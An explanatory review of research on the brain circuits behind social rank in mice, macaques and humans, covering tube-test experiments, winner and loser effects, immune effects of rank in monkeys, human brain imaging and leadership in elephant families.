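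Reinwald and colleagues measured how impulsively each mouse licked, how well it held back, how strongly it anticipated water and how quickly it adapted when the rewarded and unrewarded odours were swapped. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of these was related to rank or to how often the mouse chased others. When the researchers sorted the mice by overall learning style, cautious mice, which were good at holding back but slow to respond to a newly rewarded odour, started fewer chases than flexible mice, which adapted well to both changes. The types did not clearly differ in rank.

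So there is no sign that skilled mice rise in rank, at least with this skill and this measure. But this is only weak evidence against prestige in mice. Each mouse earned its own water, so its groupmates gained nothing from its skill and had no reason to value it. In the tubes, mice could also defer only by backing out. A better test would be to teach one mouse a skill that benefits the others, then check whether they groom it, make room for it at food or stay close to it.

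### Does the loser back out because it is afraid?

Dominance depends on fear, but a single win in the tube test shows only that one mouse let another through. If the same mouse keeps yielding to the same opponent without a struggle, the pair comes close to meeting Carlos Drews's definition of a dominance relationship. Even then, the loser might back out for reasons other than fear, such as caring less about getting through or having learned in earlier rounds that backing out ends the contest.

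Some evidence suggests that mice do respond to the opponent in front of them. Neuroscience News' *Silent Signals* describes an experiment in which male mice met strangers in a tunnel and retreated or stood their ground depending on the stranger's rank relative to their own. They judged rank by scent, and could no longer do so when the researchers disabled both systems that mice use to detect scents. In Reinwald and colleagues' enclosure, adjusting for which mouse had entered the tube first made little difference to the ranks, so a simple rule that the first mouse to arrive keeps the tube doesn't explain them either.

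Neither finding shows that the loser feared being hurt. The best evidence of that fear would be that the winner also attacks or chases the same opponent in the home cage, and the opponent flees. Some C57BL/6 pairs fit this pattern, but among CD1 males, tube winners tended to fight and chase less than the losers. So when researchers switch on certain neurons and a mouse starts to win, it may have become more willing to push without its cage-mates having any more reason to fear it.

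## Which brain circuits decide a mouse's rank?

Several connected brain circuits affect which mouse backs out of the tube. The best understood runs from the mediodorsal thalamus to the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC). Researchers have moved mice up and down the ranks by changing activity in these circuits. Nearly all the experiments used males.

Hailan Hu's laboratory published the first evidence that changing the prefrontal cortex changes rank. In *Bidirectional Control of Social Hierarchy by Synaptic Efficacy in Medial Prefrontal Cortex*, Wang and colleagues (2011) ranked mice in the tube, then recorded from thin slices of their brains. Neurons in a deep layer of the mPFC responded more strongly to excitatory input in high-ranking mice than in their subordinate cage-mates. According to the review *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates*, the individual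 responses were larger but no more frequent, which usually means that the receiving neurons have become more sensitive rather than that they are getting more signals.

High rank might have caused this difference, so the researchers used viruses to change the strength of the connections. One virus carried a gene for part of a receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter. Medical Xpress' *Social hierarchy prewired in the brain* (2011) reports that this virus made the connections almost twice as strong as in control mice. Subordinate mice that received it rose in rank, while dominant mice fell when they received a gene with the opposite effect. Another review, *Mesocorticolimbic circuit mechanisms of social dominance behavior*, reports that a second pair of genes, Ras and Rap, also moved rank up and down. A side effect of one gene is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

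Genes of this kind act slowly, though, and the experiment couldn't show what the neurons do during a contest.

### What does the prefrontal cortex do during a contest?

*History of winning remodels thalamo-PFC circuit to reinforce social dominance* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2017) reports recordings from single neurons in the dmPFC, the upper part of the mPFC, made while mice competed in the tube. Some of these neurons fired faster when a mouse pushed or resisted, but not when it retreated. Silencing the area made mice try less hard and lose more often.

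When researchers used light to stimulate part of the medial prefrontal cortex (mPFC), mice that used to lose could win within seconds. Stimulated mice won about 90% of contests against opponents that would normally have beaten them, according to Zhejiang University's *The Secret of “Winner-Effect” revealed by ZJU Scientists* (2017). Stimulation worked in the prelimbic area of the mPFC but not in two neighbouring areas (De Paula Cunha Almeida, Cum and colleagues, *Prefrontal and Subcortical c-Fos Mapping of Reward Responses*, 2025).

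Hu interpreted the effect of stimulation as an increase in "perseverance, motivational drive, grit", not aggression. Helmut Kessels, a neuroscientist who was not involved, told Scientific American that the choice of animals supported this view because the mice were cage-mates living in peace. In Science News' *Brain activity helps build an alpha male* (2017), James Curley cautioned that the tube test measures dominance between two mice and that the same mechanism may not apply in larger groups.

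Another laboratory has since repeated the stimulation experiment. Its low-ranking mice pushed significantly more, but their rise in rank was only a tendency.

### How does a win make the next win more likely?

In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, mice with more than six stimulated wins kept their higher rank after the light went off, typically for two or three days, while others fell back. The researchers had created this winner effect themselves, since these mice would probably have lost without the stimulation.

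To find out where the brain stores the effect, the researchers changed the strength of the connections from the mediodorsal thalamus to the dmPFC. Rapid bursts of stimulation can strengthen a connection for a long time (long-term potentiation), and slow stimulation can weaken it (long-term depression). Strengthening the thalamic connections raised a mouse's rank, and weakening them lowered it.

These results suggest that winning strengthens the thalamic input to a mouse's dmPFC, so the same signal from the thalamus excites the effort-related neurons more in the next contest. The mouse would then push harder or for longer, making it more likely to win again. Losing would have the opposite effect. The mouse wouldn't need to remember each contest, because the strength of the connections would summarise its record, much as an Elo rating does. *Dominance rank inference in mice via chemosensation*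 (Borak, Wai and colleagues, 2025) describes this as rank derived "as a statistic of past outcomes".

Mice that had won in the tube with stimulation also competed harder in the warm-spot test later, without any stimulation. A better pushing technique would not have helped much there, so it is more likely that the stronger connections made the mice put more effort into contests in general. Zhou and colleagues found that the same thalamic circuit was responsible for this transfer between contests.

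But every stimulated win was also a loss for the other mouse. The opponents' loser effects may have helped the stimulated mice keep their rank, even if the thalamic connections store part of the history.

### Does the same cortex matter when mice compete for food?

In the tube, a mouse shows its rank by pushing, so brain activity related to rank is hard to separate from activity related to effort. For *Cortical ensembles orchestrate social competition through hypothalamic outputs*, Padilla-Coreano, Batra and colleagues (2022) designed a contest that depended less on pushing. Mice first learned that a tone meant a sweet liquid would soon arrive at a port. Two cage-mates then competed for it over repeated trials. In 12 pairs drawn from eight mice, the mouse with the higher tube rank won 68 of 92 trials (74%).

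The researchers recorded mPFC neurons with wireless devices and trained a computer program to find patterns in the activity. From the activity alone, the program could predict which mouse in a pair ranked higher and, about 30 seconds before the trial began, which would win. In mice without recording devices, eventual winners were closer to the port than eventual losers 5 seconds before the tone, but not 20 to 30 seconds before it. So the early signal probably reflects more than where the mouse was standing.

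The program predicted rank more accurately than it predicted wins, and it could predict rank even when a mouse was alone. This suggests that the mPFC may represent rank itself, though Padilla-Coreano and colleagues could not rule out that the activity represented a particular cage-mate and the mouse's history with it. The two explanations are hard to separate in a stable cage, because a mouse usually loses to the same cage-mates.

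The researchers then traced two outputs of the mPFC, one to the amygdala and one to the lateral hypothalamus, an area involved in feeding and social behaviour. The neurons that project to the hypothalamus responded more strongly to the reward than those that project to the amygdala, but only during competition. Stimulating the neurons that project to the hypothalamus made mice win more rewards, hold the port for longer and spend less time displaced from it. It did not change how the mice sought rewards alone, how much they ate at home, how anxious they were or their general effort, so it seems to have affected competition and not simply appetite.

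### What happens when a subordinate challenges a superior?

Fetcho, Hall and colleagues (2023), in *Regulation of social interaction in mice by a frontostriatal circuit*, studied neurons that run from the lower part of the mPFC to the nucleus accumbens, a deep brain region involved in motivation and reward. In the tube test, these neurons became more active when a subordinate started to push a dominant cage-mate, but not when a dominant mouse pushed a subordinate or when either mouse resisted or retreated.

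The extra activity varied with the opponent. A middle-ranking mouse showed it when pushing a superior but not an inferior. With unfamiliar opponents, the difference between dominant and subordinate mice disappeared, so the response seems to depend on a relationship the mouse has learned.

The researchers next silenced the pathway. Subordinates pushed dominant cage-mates less often but were no less likely to win, and dominant mice behaved as before. Stimulating the pathway did not make subordinates push more, although stimulating the dmPFC did when the same laboratory repeated Zhou and colleagues' experiment. The pathway therefore helps a subordinate start a challenge, but nothing in these experiments suggests that it determines who wins.

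This pathway may also help mice cope with defeat. After repeated attacks by aggressive mice, it was more active in mice that still approached others than in those that avoided them. Silencing it made defeated mice less sociable.

### How does a hierarchy form among strangers?

Cage-mates have usually established their ranks before an experiment starts. To watch a hierarchy form, Nelson, Kapoor and colleagues housed male mice alone and then introduced them to each other in groups of three or four (*Molecular and neural control of social hierarchy by forebrain-thalamocortical circuit*, 2025). For about a week, the mice took turns as intruders in each other's cages, where they could chase and attack one another. For another week, the same mice faced each other in the tube test.

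Tube results among strangers were inconsistent without the cage encounters, but the mice formed stable ranks after them. Defensive behaviour in the cages, such as avoiding the other mouse, predicted which mice would rank highest, while attacks did not. Mice that later ranked first or second were less defensive than those that ranked third or fourth, and the best predictor was how defensive a mouse was compared with its opponent. Body weight was unrelated to rank.

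This is some of the best evidence that fear matters in the tube, because the mice that backed out had already been avoiding their opponents in a place where they could get hurt. It doesn't show that future leaders were born bolder, since a mouse that did well in its first few encounters may have become less defensive in later ones. The finding also doesn't apply to all mice. Earlier work has linked high rank to more aggression among males that live together.

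After tube contests, the researchers counted cells with signs of recent activity in 25 brain regions of top- and bottom-ranked mice. Most regions looked similar in the two groups, but the mediodorsal thalamus was more active in top-ranked mice, and the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies along the brain's midline, was more active in bottom-ranked ones.

The thalamus mattered most while the hierarchy was forming. When every mouse in a group had damage to the mediodorsal thalamus before the hierarchy formed, the hierarchy was less stable, even though the mice attacked as much as others and still recognised each other. Damage after the hierarchy had formed did not disrupt it in the same way, although mice took longer to settle contests.

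The thalamus also affected how mice responded to scent. When the researchers dabbed urine from a top-ranked male onto a bottom-ranked one, the bottom-ranked male temporarily did better in 66% of trials. The urine did not have this effect in groups with thalamic damage.

#### What changes in the thalamus?

Nelson and colleagues found two groups of neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus, one of which fired much more readily than the other. The ratio of more excitable to less excitable cells was five times as high in top-ranked mice as in other mice.

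Part of the reason was TRPM3, a protein channel that lets charged particles such as calcium into a cell, making the cell easier to excite. In one type of thalamic neuron, the gene for TRPM3 was more active in top-ranked mice than in third-ranked ones. More than 80% of the thalamic cells active after tube contests were of this type.

The inputs to the thalamus differed too. Top-ranked mice had stronger excitatory connections from the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, while lower-ranked mice had stronger inhibitory connections from the basal forebrain. Both differences would make the thalamus more active in a high-ranking mouse.

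#### Why would winning quieten part of the cortex?

Signals from the thalamus directly excite the main output neurons in the back part of the anterior cingulate cortex within about 2 milliseconds. They also excite local inhibitory cells, which suppress the same output neurons about 2 milliseconds later. The suppression outweighs the excitation, so more activity in the thalamus reduces output from this part of the cingulate. When researchers blocked the inhibition with a drug, thalamic signals increased the output instead.

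During tube contests, output neurons in the dmPFC were more active in top-ranked mice than in third-ranked ones, while output neurons in the cingulate were less active. Nelson and colleagues suggest that high activity in the dmPFC may encourage a mouse to approach and that low activity in the cingulate may make its opponent seem less threatening. Their explanation would fit the finding about defensive behaviour, but they did not test it directly.

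Changing the circuit at several points changed how well mice competed.

| What the researchers did | What happened in the tube |
|---|---|
| Activated neurons in the mediodorsal thalamus | Fourth-ranked mice did better |
| Inhibited those neurons | No change |
| Activated TRPM3 in the thalamus | Third-ranked mice did better |
| Blocked TRPM3 in the thalamus | Second-ranked mice did worse |
| Activated the orbitofrontal input to the thalamus | Third-ranked mice did better |
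| Activated the inhibitory basal forebrain input | Second-ranked mice did worse |
| Activated inhibitory cells in the cingulate | Fourth-ranked mice did better |
| Inhibited those cells | Top-ranked mice did worse |

Only the last change lowered a top-ranked mouse's rank. Once a hierarchy exists, it seems easier to make a low-ranking mouse compete than to make a high-ranking one give way. The researchers also don't know whether mice with more TRPM3 are more likely to rise or whether rising increases it.

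#### Does cingulate activity follow rank or winning?

Top-ranked mice nearly always win, which makes it hard to separate rank from winning. Second-ranked mice beat those below them and lose to the one above. Nelson and colleagues recorded single neurons in the cingulate of mice of different ranks and counted how many increased or decreased their activity during each contest.

| Mouse and result | Neurons that became less active | Neurons that became more active |
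|---|---|---|
| First-ranked, beating third-ranked | 58.2% | 18.7% |
| Second-ranked, beating third-ranked | 48.7% | 29.2% |
| Second-ranked, losing to first-ranked | 26.7% | 42.0% |
| Third-ranked, losing to first-ranked | 26.8% | 50.3% |

Brain activity in the second-ranked mice resembled that of top-ranked mice when they won and that of third-ranked mice when they lost, so it followed the result much more closely than rank. When a first-ranked mouse beat a third-ranked one, activity in both the dmPFC and the cingulate began to change about seven seconds before the two mice touched, so it wasn't only a reaction to the result. In losers, activity changed only on contact.

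### Do winning and losing leave separate traces?

Mao-Ting Hsu's research at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST) suggests that winner and loser effects are at least partly separate, whereas Zhou and colleagues' experiments on strengthening and weakening connections suggest that they might be two directions of one process. Hsu describes the research in a doctoral thesis, *Cholinergic Interneurons of the Dorsomedial Striatum Mediate Winner-Loser Effects*, and in a 2025 paper with Jeffery Wickens and others.

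Hsu ranked mice within their home cages, then matched dominant mice against dominant mice from other cages, and subordinates against subordinates. Dominant mice that lost then fell in rank at home, and subordinates that won rose. Their cage-mates had not taken part in these matches, so the change must have started in the mouse that competed. This design avoids the problem with Zhou and colleagues' stimulated wins.

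Hsu then destroyed the cholinergic interneurons, a small group of cells in the dorsomedial striatum, a region that helps animals adapt their behaviour when circumstances change. After that, losing to an outsider had less effect on a dominant mouse's rank at home. OIST's *The loser's brain* reports that the winner effect did not change, and similarly ranked mice from different cages could still form hierarchies. Hsu's team suggests that the winner effect is a form of learning from reward, while the loser effect involves adapting decisions to a new situation.

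The losers in this comparison had started out dominant and the winners subordinate, so the cells might matter more for changes in dominant mice than for losing itself. Testing the loser effect in middle-ranking mice, which can move up or down, would help separate the two explanations.

Another study places the effects of losing partly outside the prefrontal cortex. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Historical loss weakens competitive behavior by remodeling ventral hippocampal dynamics*, made mice lose repeatedly to a genetically altered strain that behaves dominantly. When the losers then competed with strangers for a food pellet, they tried to snatch it as often as other mice but gave up sooner and retreated more. Fewer cells were active in the lower part of their hippocampus, a region best known for its role in memory, while activity in the mPFC did not clearly differ. Restoring a protein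 called Grina in the hippocampus reversed the effect of the losses.

A brainstem pathway that most vertebrates share may help a mouse decide when to give up. In zebrafish, part of this pathway affects whether a fish keeps fighting or surrenders. In *The habenula-interpeduncular nucleus-median raphe pathway regulates the outcome of social dominance conflicts*, Matsumata, Hirao and colleagues (2025) found that the pathway also affects the outcome of conflicts in mice.

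Real fights produce another kind of winner effect. The Transmitter's *Synaptic changes shape winning mice into bullies* describes work from Dayu Lin's laboratory, in which mice fought for 1, 5 or 10 days in a row. Winners attacked sooner and for longer each day. After ten days of winning, they attacked strangers faster than familiar opponents, and a week alone did not calm them.

These changes involved a part of the hypothalamus that controls attack. After five days of wins, this region received stronger signals from the amygdala. By the tenth day, the general increase in signalling had faded, but the neurons still had more of the large, mushroom-shaped contact points that can stabilise a connection. Blocking the circuit prevented the changes. So winning fights makes a mouse more aggressive through a circuit well away from the dmPFC, where stimulation seemed to make mice persistent without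 making them aggressive.

### Is effort in a contest different from other effort?

A circuit that made mice more energetic would help them win without having much to do with rank. *Glutamatergic projections from the substantia nigra pars reticulata* (2026) tested this possibility with neurons in the substantia nigra, a region deep in the brain that helps control movement and reward. The neurons became more active when a mouse pushed an opponent or pushed back, but not when it walked through an empty tube, pushed a ball out of the tube or made an effort to interact with another mouse without competing.

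Stimulating these neurons before a mouse entered the tube raised its rank for at least four days. It didn't change how hard the mouse pushed the ball, how strong its grip was or how often it attacked. Inhibiting the neurons lowered the mouse's rank for about eight hours, and the mouse also spent less time in the warm corner. The researchers then stimulated four of the places these neurons connect to, and only stimulating the dorsal raphe nucleus, the brain's main source of serotonin, raised rank.

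Two side effects make the results harder to interpret. Stimulating the neurons themselves made mice move around more in an open arena, and stimulating their connections to the raphe made them less anxious. The researchers accept that lower anxiety might have caused the rise in rank. Each group also had only seven or eight stimulated mice.

Most of the inhibited mice returned to their old rank within a day, even though they had just lost several contests. The researchers suggest that lasting changes depend on precise timing. Light can activate neurons just as a contest takes place, which may strengthen the right connections, but a drug can't be timed so precisely. Alternatively, a few losses may not be enough to overturn an established rank.

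### What do these circuits compute?

Neurons in the dmPFC and the substantia nigra both become more active when a mouse pushes, and stimulating either makes it push more. Hu's idea of persistence, if it means persistence against a rival, fits these findings better than physical effort alone, because the neurons in the substantia nigra did not respond when a mouse pushed a ball.

An expectation of who will win would explain more of the results. Activity in the dmPFC and the cingulate changes seconds before an eventual winner touches its opponent, and mPFC activity predicts the winner of a food contest about half a minute ahead. The expectation could plausibly be based on a record of past wins, stored in the connections from the thalamus. But a mouse that has already decided to push hard is also likely to win, so this activity may reflect that decision rather than a forecast.

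The main evidence that brain activity reflects rank itself comes from Padilla-Coreano and colleagues, who could identify a mouse's rank from its mPFC activity even when it was alone. De Paula Cunha Almeida and colleagues found something similar in 28 male CD1 mice. They compared brain activity in mice that got rewards alone, beside a cage-mate or in competition, and rank-related differences were clearest in the mice that were alone. But ranks based on winning rewards, marking territory and fighting each matched a different pattern of brain activity. If the brain held a single signal for rank, the three patterns should have been more alike.

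The evidence best fits the idea that several circuits together set how willing a mouse is to compete with a particular opponent, given its past wins and losses and what it senses about the other animal. Rank would then result from many such decisions, and the brain might not need to represent it separately. This would also explain how a second-ranked mouse can give way to one cage-mate and push out another a few minutes later.

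None of these experiments tested deference to skill. The mice competed for passage, food, warmth or territory, and the loser gained nothing from the winner's abilities. The circuits could be specific to dominance, or they could affect any decision to yield. To find out, researchers would have to record from these circuits while a mouse gave way to a companion that was useful to it but could not hurt it.

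## Do monkeys and humans use the same rank circuitry?

Many of the same brain regions seem to be involved in rank in mice, monkeys and humans, but much less is known about what those regions do in primates. Researchers have switched circuits on and off in mice and seen rank change, while in monkeys and humans they have mostly compared brains or recorded activity. A monkey's rank also depends on relationships that the tube test used in mice doesn't measure.

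### How do macaques and baboons get their rank?

A female macaque usually takes a rank close to her mother's, and her relatives support her in disputes. She can therefore outrank a bigger, stronger female from a lower-ranking family without having beaten her. Males usually leave the group they were born in and must establish themselves among strangers. According to *The epigenetic impacts of social stress*, male baboons and macaques reach high rank by winning fights, but may then keep it with little more than a threatening look. Females rely more on friendships and coalitions. Noonan, Sallet and colleagues (2014) point out in *A Neural Circuit Covarying with Social Hierarchy in Macaques* that male macaques need allies too.

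Subordinates often signal that they accept their position, for example by silently baring their teeth or moving away before a dispute starts. These signals reveal more in some species than in others. In *Toward neuroanatomical and cognitive foundations of macaque social tolerance grades*, Silvere, Lamy and colleagues (2026) compare macaques on a four-grade scale from strict to tolerant. In tolerant species, subordinates retaliate more often, the dominant animal doesn't always win, and daughters inherit their mothers' rank less reliably. Most macaque brain research uses rhesus and long-tailed macaques, so its findings may not apply to the more tolerant species.

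In the tube test, a mouse faces one opponent and can win by refusing to back out. A macaque may also have to face its opponent's mother and sisters, so it needs to know how other monkeys are related and who is likely to help whom. Persistence can therefore explain only part of its rank.

### Do high-ranking monkeys have different brains?

Noonan and colleagues scanned the brains of 25 captive macaques, 22 of them male, that lived in groups of two to five. Higher-ranking monkeys had more grey matter in the amygdala, the back of the hypothalamus and a part of the brainstem that includes the serotonin-producing raphe nucleus. Lower-ranking monkeys had more in parts of the striatum. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for age, weight and sex.

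Four to five months later, the team scanned 15 of the males again and reassessed their ranks. Eleven of the 12 places they checked (six on each side of the brain) still showed the link with rank. This makes measurement error less likely, but it doesn't show that the pattern holds in other monkeys.

The researchers also measured activity while the monkeys were under anaesthetic. In subordinates, activity in the amygdala tended to rise and fall with activity in the hypothalamus and the raphe, while in dominant monkeys it tended to fall as activity in those regions rose. Noonan and colleagues could not explain the direction of this relationship.

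Group size was not clearly related to any of these deep regions, even in a larger sample of 36 monkeys. But two areas of cortex, one in the temporal lobe and one near the front of the brain, had more grey matter both in higher-ranking monkeys and in those from larger groups. Noonan and colleagues suggest that these areas help a monkey keep track of others and form alliances, which could raise its rank. This explanation fits what is distinctive about monkey rank, but they did not measure alliances.

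Brain differences might help a monkey rise in rank, or holding high rank might change its brain. Noonan and colleagues say that repeatedly moving monkeys between groups could help settle this, but would harm the animals' welfare.

Silvere and colleagues compared 42 brains from 12 macaque species and found that the most tolerant species had larger amygdalas, relative to total brain size, than the strictest ones. They suggest that tolerant societies are less predictable and so require more social attention. The comparison is tentative because it averages only 3.5 brains per species, but it shows why a large amygdala isn't simply a sign of a domineering monkey, and why a region's size is a poor guide to what it does.

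### How do monkeys' neurons respond to another monkey's rank?

One experiment recorded single neurons in two male rhesus monkeys that had lived in the same group of ten males for more than five years. The monkeys looked at photographs of eight groupmates with neutral expressions. In other trials, they saw abstract patterns that signalled zero, one or two drops of liquid.

In the amygdala, 31% of 196 neurons responded differently depending on the rank of the monkey in the photograph, compared with 17% of 134 in the orbitofrontal cortex and 6% of 187 in the anterior cingulate cortex. Nearly two-thirds of the rank-sensitive amygdala neurons responded more to dominant monkeys, and the rest responded more to subordinate ones.

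To compare rank with reward, the researchers trained a computer program to tell from amygdala activity whether a monkey was looking at a pattern that signalled a two-drop reward or no reward. They then ran the program on activity recorded while the monkey looked at faces. It tended to classify the top-ranked monkey as a large reward and the bottom-ranked one as no reward, although it could barely separate the fourth-ranked monkey from the fifth. The method did not work with activity from the two cortical areas, even though both responded clearly to rewards.

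The match between high rank and large reward lasted about 300 milliseconds. For the next 300, the program tended to match high rank with small reward instead, apparently because different neurons had become more important. The amygdala therefore doesn't seem to represent a dominant monkey simply as something good. Excitement is also unlikely to explain the match, because a dominant monkey probably wouldn't stop being exciting within a fraction of a second.

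Rank and reward don't overlap in this way everywhere in the brain. The review *Dynamic influences on the neural encoding of social valence* reports that neurons in the ventral striatum, a region important for reward, respond to the rank of a face, but that few of them respond to a liquid reward.

These experiments measured a monkey's response to another animal's rank, whereas most of the mouse recordings were made while the animal itself was competing. In an experiment closer to the mouse work, cited by Noonan and colleagues, monkeys competed to grab food. Some neurons in the caudate, part of the striatum, became less active when a monkey was submissive and its competitor was taking most of the food.

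### Has anyone changed a monkey's rank by changing its brain?

Noonan and colleagues describe the clearest example, an experiment in which researchers removed the dominant animal from groups of vervet monkeys, then raised or lowered serotonin in one of the remaining monkeys. Monkeys with raised serotonin were more likely to become dominant. This fits the finding in mice that stimulating connections to the dorsal raphe raises rank. But changing serotonin levels can affect many parts of the brain, so the experiment doesn't identify a circuit.

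Damage to the amygdala has caused monkeys to fall in rank in some experiments but not others. Even a clear fall would be hard to interpret, because a monkey that no longer recognises threats might lose rank for that reason alone.

Newer methods can block a single brain pathway. In *Clarifying the neural circuit mechanisms of spontaneous social behavior in macaques*, Ninomiya, Kaneko and colleagues (2026) studied two pairs of male Japanese macaques. They used chemogenetics to block signals from the amygdala to the nucleus accumbens in the dominant monkey of each pair. These monkeys then mounted their partners less, but neither grooming nor fighting clearly changed.

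This is rare evidence that a specific pathway affects social behaviour in freely moving monkeys. The pathway's connection with rank is less certain, because mounting can either assert dominance or ease tension. The researchers did not test whether the dominant monkeys lost their position.

### What does a change of rank do to a monkey?

Researchers have also changed monkeys' ranks and measured the effects on their bodies. In *Social status alters immune regulation and response to infection in macaques*, Snyder-Mackler, Sanz and colleagues (2016) formed nine groups of five female rhesus macaques by introducing them one at a time. Females that joined earlier tended to rank higher, somewhat like the "first to arrive keeps it" rule in the hawk–dove game.

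After a year, the researchers put females of the same or neighbouring ranks together in new groups. Five females that had all been at the top could not all stay there, and some that had been at the bottom had to rise. A female's rank in the first year was almost unrelated to her rank in the second (a correlation of 0.06), so the researchers could separate the effects of rank from lasting differences between the monkeys.

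Rank affected the activity of 1,676 genes in natural killer cells, which attack infected cells, and 284 in helper T cells, which coordinate immune responses. It had no detectable effect in monocytes, another type of immune cell. About 80% of the affected genes in natural killer cells responded to rank in the same direction in both years, so gene activity largely followed a female's current position. When the team exposed blood samples to a substance from bacteria, those from low-ranking females showed a stronger inflammatory response.

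Low-ranking females received more harassment and took part in less grooming. Grooming helped explain the effect of rank on 33% of the affected genes in natural killer cells, compared with 8% for harassment. Low rank may therefore harm a monkey's health through a lack of friendly contact as well as through fear.

Some effects of rank may outlast the rank. Barroso-Batista, Campbell and colleagues (2026) used the same method with 47 females and gave them a flu vaccine (*Adaptive immune responses to vaccination reflect social status at first exposure*). Females in the top quarter of the rankings had an antibody response about 50% stronger than those in the bottom quarter. The researchers then changed the groups and gave a booster about a year after the first dose. The response to the booster was related to a female's rank at the first vaccination. It was not clearly related to her current rank,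 but that result was uncertain, so current rank may still have had some effect.

These experiments give strong evidence that rank affects the immune system, at least in captive females, but they did not measure the brain. *Social status impacts T-cell responses through synapse strength in the prefrontal cortex* suggests that the strength of prefrontal connections may be one link between rank and immunity. Wang and colleagues had earlier changed the strength of these connections to move mice up and down the ranks.

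### What do human brain scans show?

NIMH's *Human Brain Appears “Hard-Wired” for Hierarchy* (2008) describes an experiment by Caroline Zink and others at the US National Institute of Mental Health. While 72 people played a computer game for money, they saw pictures and scores of one player ranked above them and one ranked below. The researchers told participants that the ranks reflected skill, but they had fixed the results and invented the other players.

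Participants knew that the other players' scores could not affect their winnings, and the researchers had told them to ignore the scores. Even so, seeing a superior player activated an area near the front of the brain involved in judging people. When ranks could change, seeing a superior also activated the mPFC and deeper areas involved in emotion. The ventral striatum responded as strongly to a possible change in rank as to money.

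Zink concluded that the processing of hierarchy "seems to be hard-wired". The experiment shows that people pay attention to rank even when it doesn't matter to the task, but not that this is innate. The participants could have learned it from years in schools and other groups where rank did matter.

In *Dynamical Representation of Dominance Relationships in the Human Rostromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, Ligneul, Obeso and colleagues (2016) studied how people learn who is likely to beat them. Participants played a competitive game against three opponents of different skill. Activity in the rostromedial prefrontal cortex, towards the front of the mPFC, tracked each opponent's standing as the participant won and lost. In a second experiment, the researchers passed a weak electric current through the scalp over this area. Participants then gave wins more weight relative to losses when learning where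 they stood. The current had no such effect when they made non-competitive choices for money.

People can also learn a hierarchy without competing. In *Transcranial direct current stimulation suggests a causal role*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked 128 people to imagine they had just joined a company. The participants learned the ranks of its staff, including their own, and which galaxies contained the most minerals. With sham stimulation, they were about 2 percentage points more accurate on the staff than on the galaxies. Current in one direction over the medial prefrontal cortex turned this into a disadvantage of about 2 points, and current in the opposite direction increased the advantage to about 6 points.

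These two experiments provide causal evidence in humans, but the current spreads too widely to isolate a circuit. In Qu and colleagues' experiment, the effect was also small, and overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. Both experiments changed how people learned about rank, but neither changed anyone's rank in a real group.

The amygdala may be more specific to social rank than some other regions. *The Emergence and Representation of Knowledge about Social and Nonsocial Hierarchies* found that it was involved when people learned about social hierarchies, whereas the hippocampus was involved in learning about hierarchies of any kind.

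### Was the rank in these experiments dominance or prestige?

The experiments used the word "rank" for quite different things.

| Experiment | What set the rank | Could a superior harm the participant? |
|---|---|---|
| Monkeys viewing groupmates | Aggression and submission | Yes |
| Zink's game, described by NIMH | Supposed skill | No |
| Ligneul and colleagues | Wins and losses against opponents of different skill | Only by winning |
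| Qu and colleagues | Position in an imaginary company | No, though a real boss could |

Zink's game comes closest to testing prestige, because the superior players had supposedly earned their rank through skill and could not punish anyone. But the participants did not defer to them, ask to learn from them or give anything up. So the game measured how people respond to someone who is better at a task, which may be only one part of prestige.

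Ligneul and colleagues say their participants learned "dominance", but stronger opponents in their game were also more skilled. The brain activity could reflect an expectation of losing, respect for the opponent's ability, or both. None of these experiments compared a feared person with an admired one of equal rank, so they can't show whether dominance and prestige use the same circuitry.

### How much of the circuitry is shared?

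Across species, the brain areas and systems most often linked to rank are the amygdala, the striatum, the medial prefrontal cortex and the serotonin system. *The Neural Circuit Architecture of Social Hierarchy in Rodents and Primates* notes that findings in rodents and primates don't match perfectly, but finds considerable evidence for a common network. That conclusion is reasonable if it means that similar regions take part. But most of these regions are also involved in reward, threat or choice in general, so their involvement doesn't show that evolution has preserved a circuit specifically for rank.

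The claim that mice and primates use the same prefrontal circuit is much harder to support, because scientists disagree about which prefrontal areas correspond. The mouse mPFC resembles primate prefrontal cortex in its connections, since both exchange signals with the mediodorsal thalamus. But much of the primate prefrontal cortex has a distinct layer of small, densely packed cells that the mouse mPFC lacks. Researchers who match areas by cell layers therefore place the mouse mPFC closer to the primate anterior cingulate cortex and its neighbours, and think mice may have no equivalent of some primate areas. Others match areas by function, which can give yet another answer.

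Neighbouring brain areas can behave in opposite ways. Nelson and colleagues found that output neurons in part of the cingulate became less active when a mouse won, whereas earlier studies found the opposite in the dmPFC. Matching a human area to the wrong mouse area could therefore reverse the prediction.

Humans and macaques are easier to compare, since they last shared an ancestor about 25 million years ago, according to *Social environmental effects on gene regulation*. But none of the primate experiments described here tested whether wins strengthen the connections from the mediodorsal thalamus to the prefrontal cortex, as they seem to in mice, so the best-supported account of how winning changes the brain is still based on mice.

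## Do animals follow those who know more?

An animal that knows where to find food could gain a following without winning any contests. Such cases are hard to identify because "leadership" can mean going first, being followed, or being followed for one's knowledge. An elephant at the front of a line may just be going first. The others are following it only if they would have stayed put or gone elsewhere without it, and they are following it for its knowledge only if they would be less inclined to follow it if it knew less.

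In male elephants, it is hard to tell whether others follow an individual for its knowledge or for some other reason. *Importance of old bulls* reports that in all-male groups of African savannah elephants, mature males were more likely than adolescents to walk in front. They may know the area better, but they are also bigger and might walk faster. The researchers expected the pattern to differ between the wet and dry seasons, but it did not. *The use of vocal coordination in male African elephant group departures* describes the "let's go" rumbles that males make before a group leaves. The three males most likely to start these rumbles had strong social ties, and one was also the most dominant, so friendship or rank could explain their influence.

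### What do older matriarchs know?

Female savannah elephants live in families led by a matriarch, usually the oldest female. In Amboseli National Park in Kenya, Karen McComb and others played recorded calls to families and watched for bunching, in which the adults draw together to protect the calves.

In the first experiment, elephant families heard calls from elephants they knew and from strangers. According to the University of Sussex's *Why elephants need good memories* (2001), families with 55-year-old matriarchs were "several thousand times" more likely to bunch together at a stranger's call than at an acquaintance's. Families with matriarchs of 35 or younger were only 1.4 times more likely.

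The larger figure can't be a simple count and almost certainly comes from a statistical model. Even if a family bunched at every stranger's call, a count would give this figure only if the family also heard thousands of familiar calls and bunched at just one. The figure is therefore good evidence that older matriarchs' families told the callers apart better, but not of how much better.

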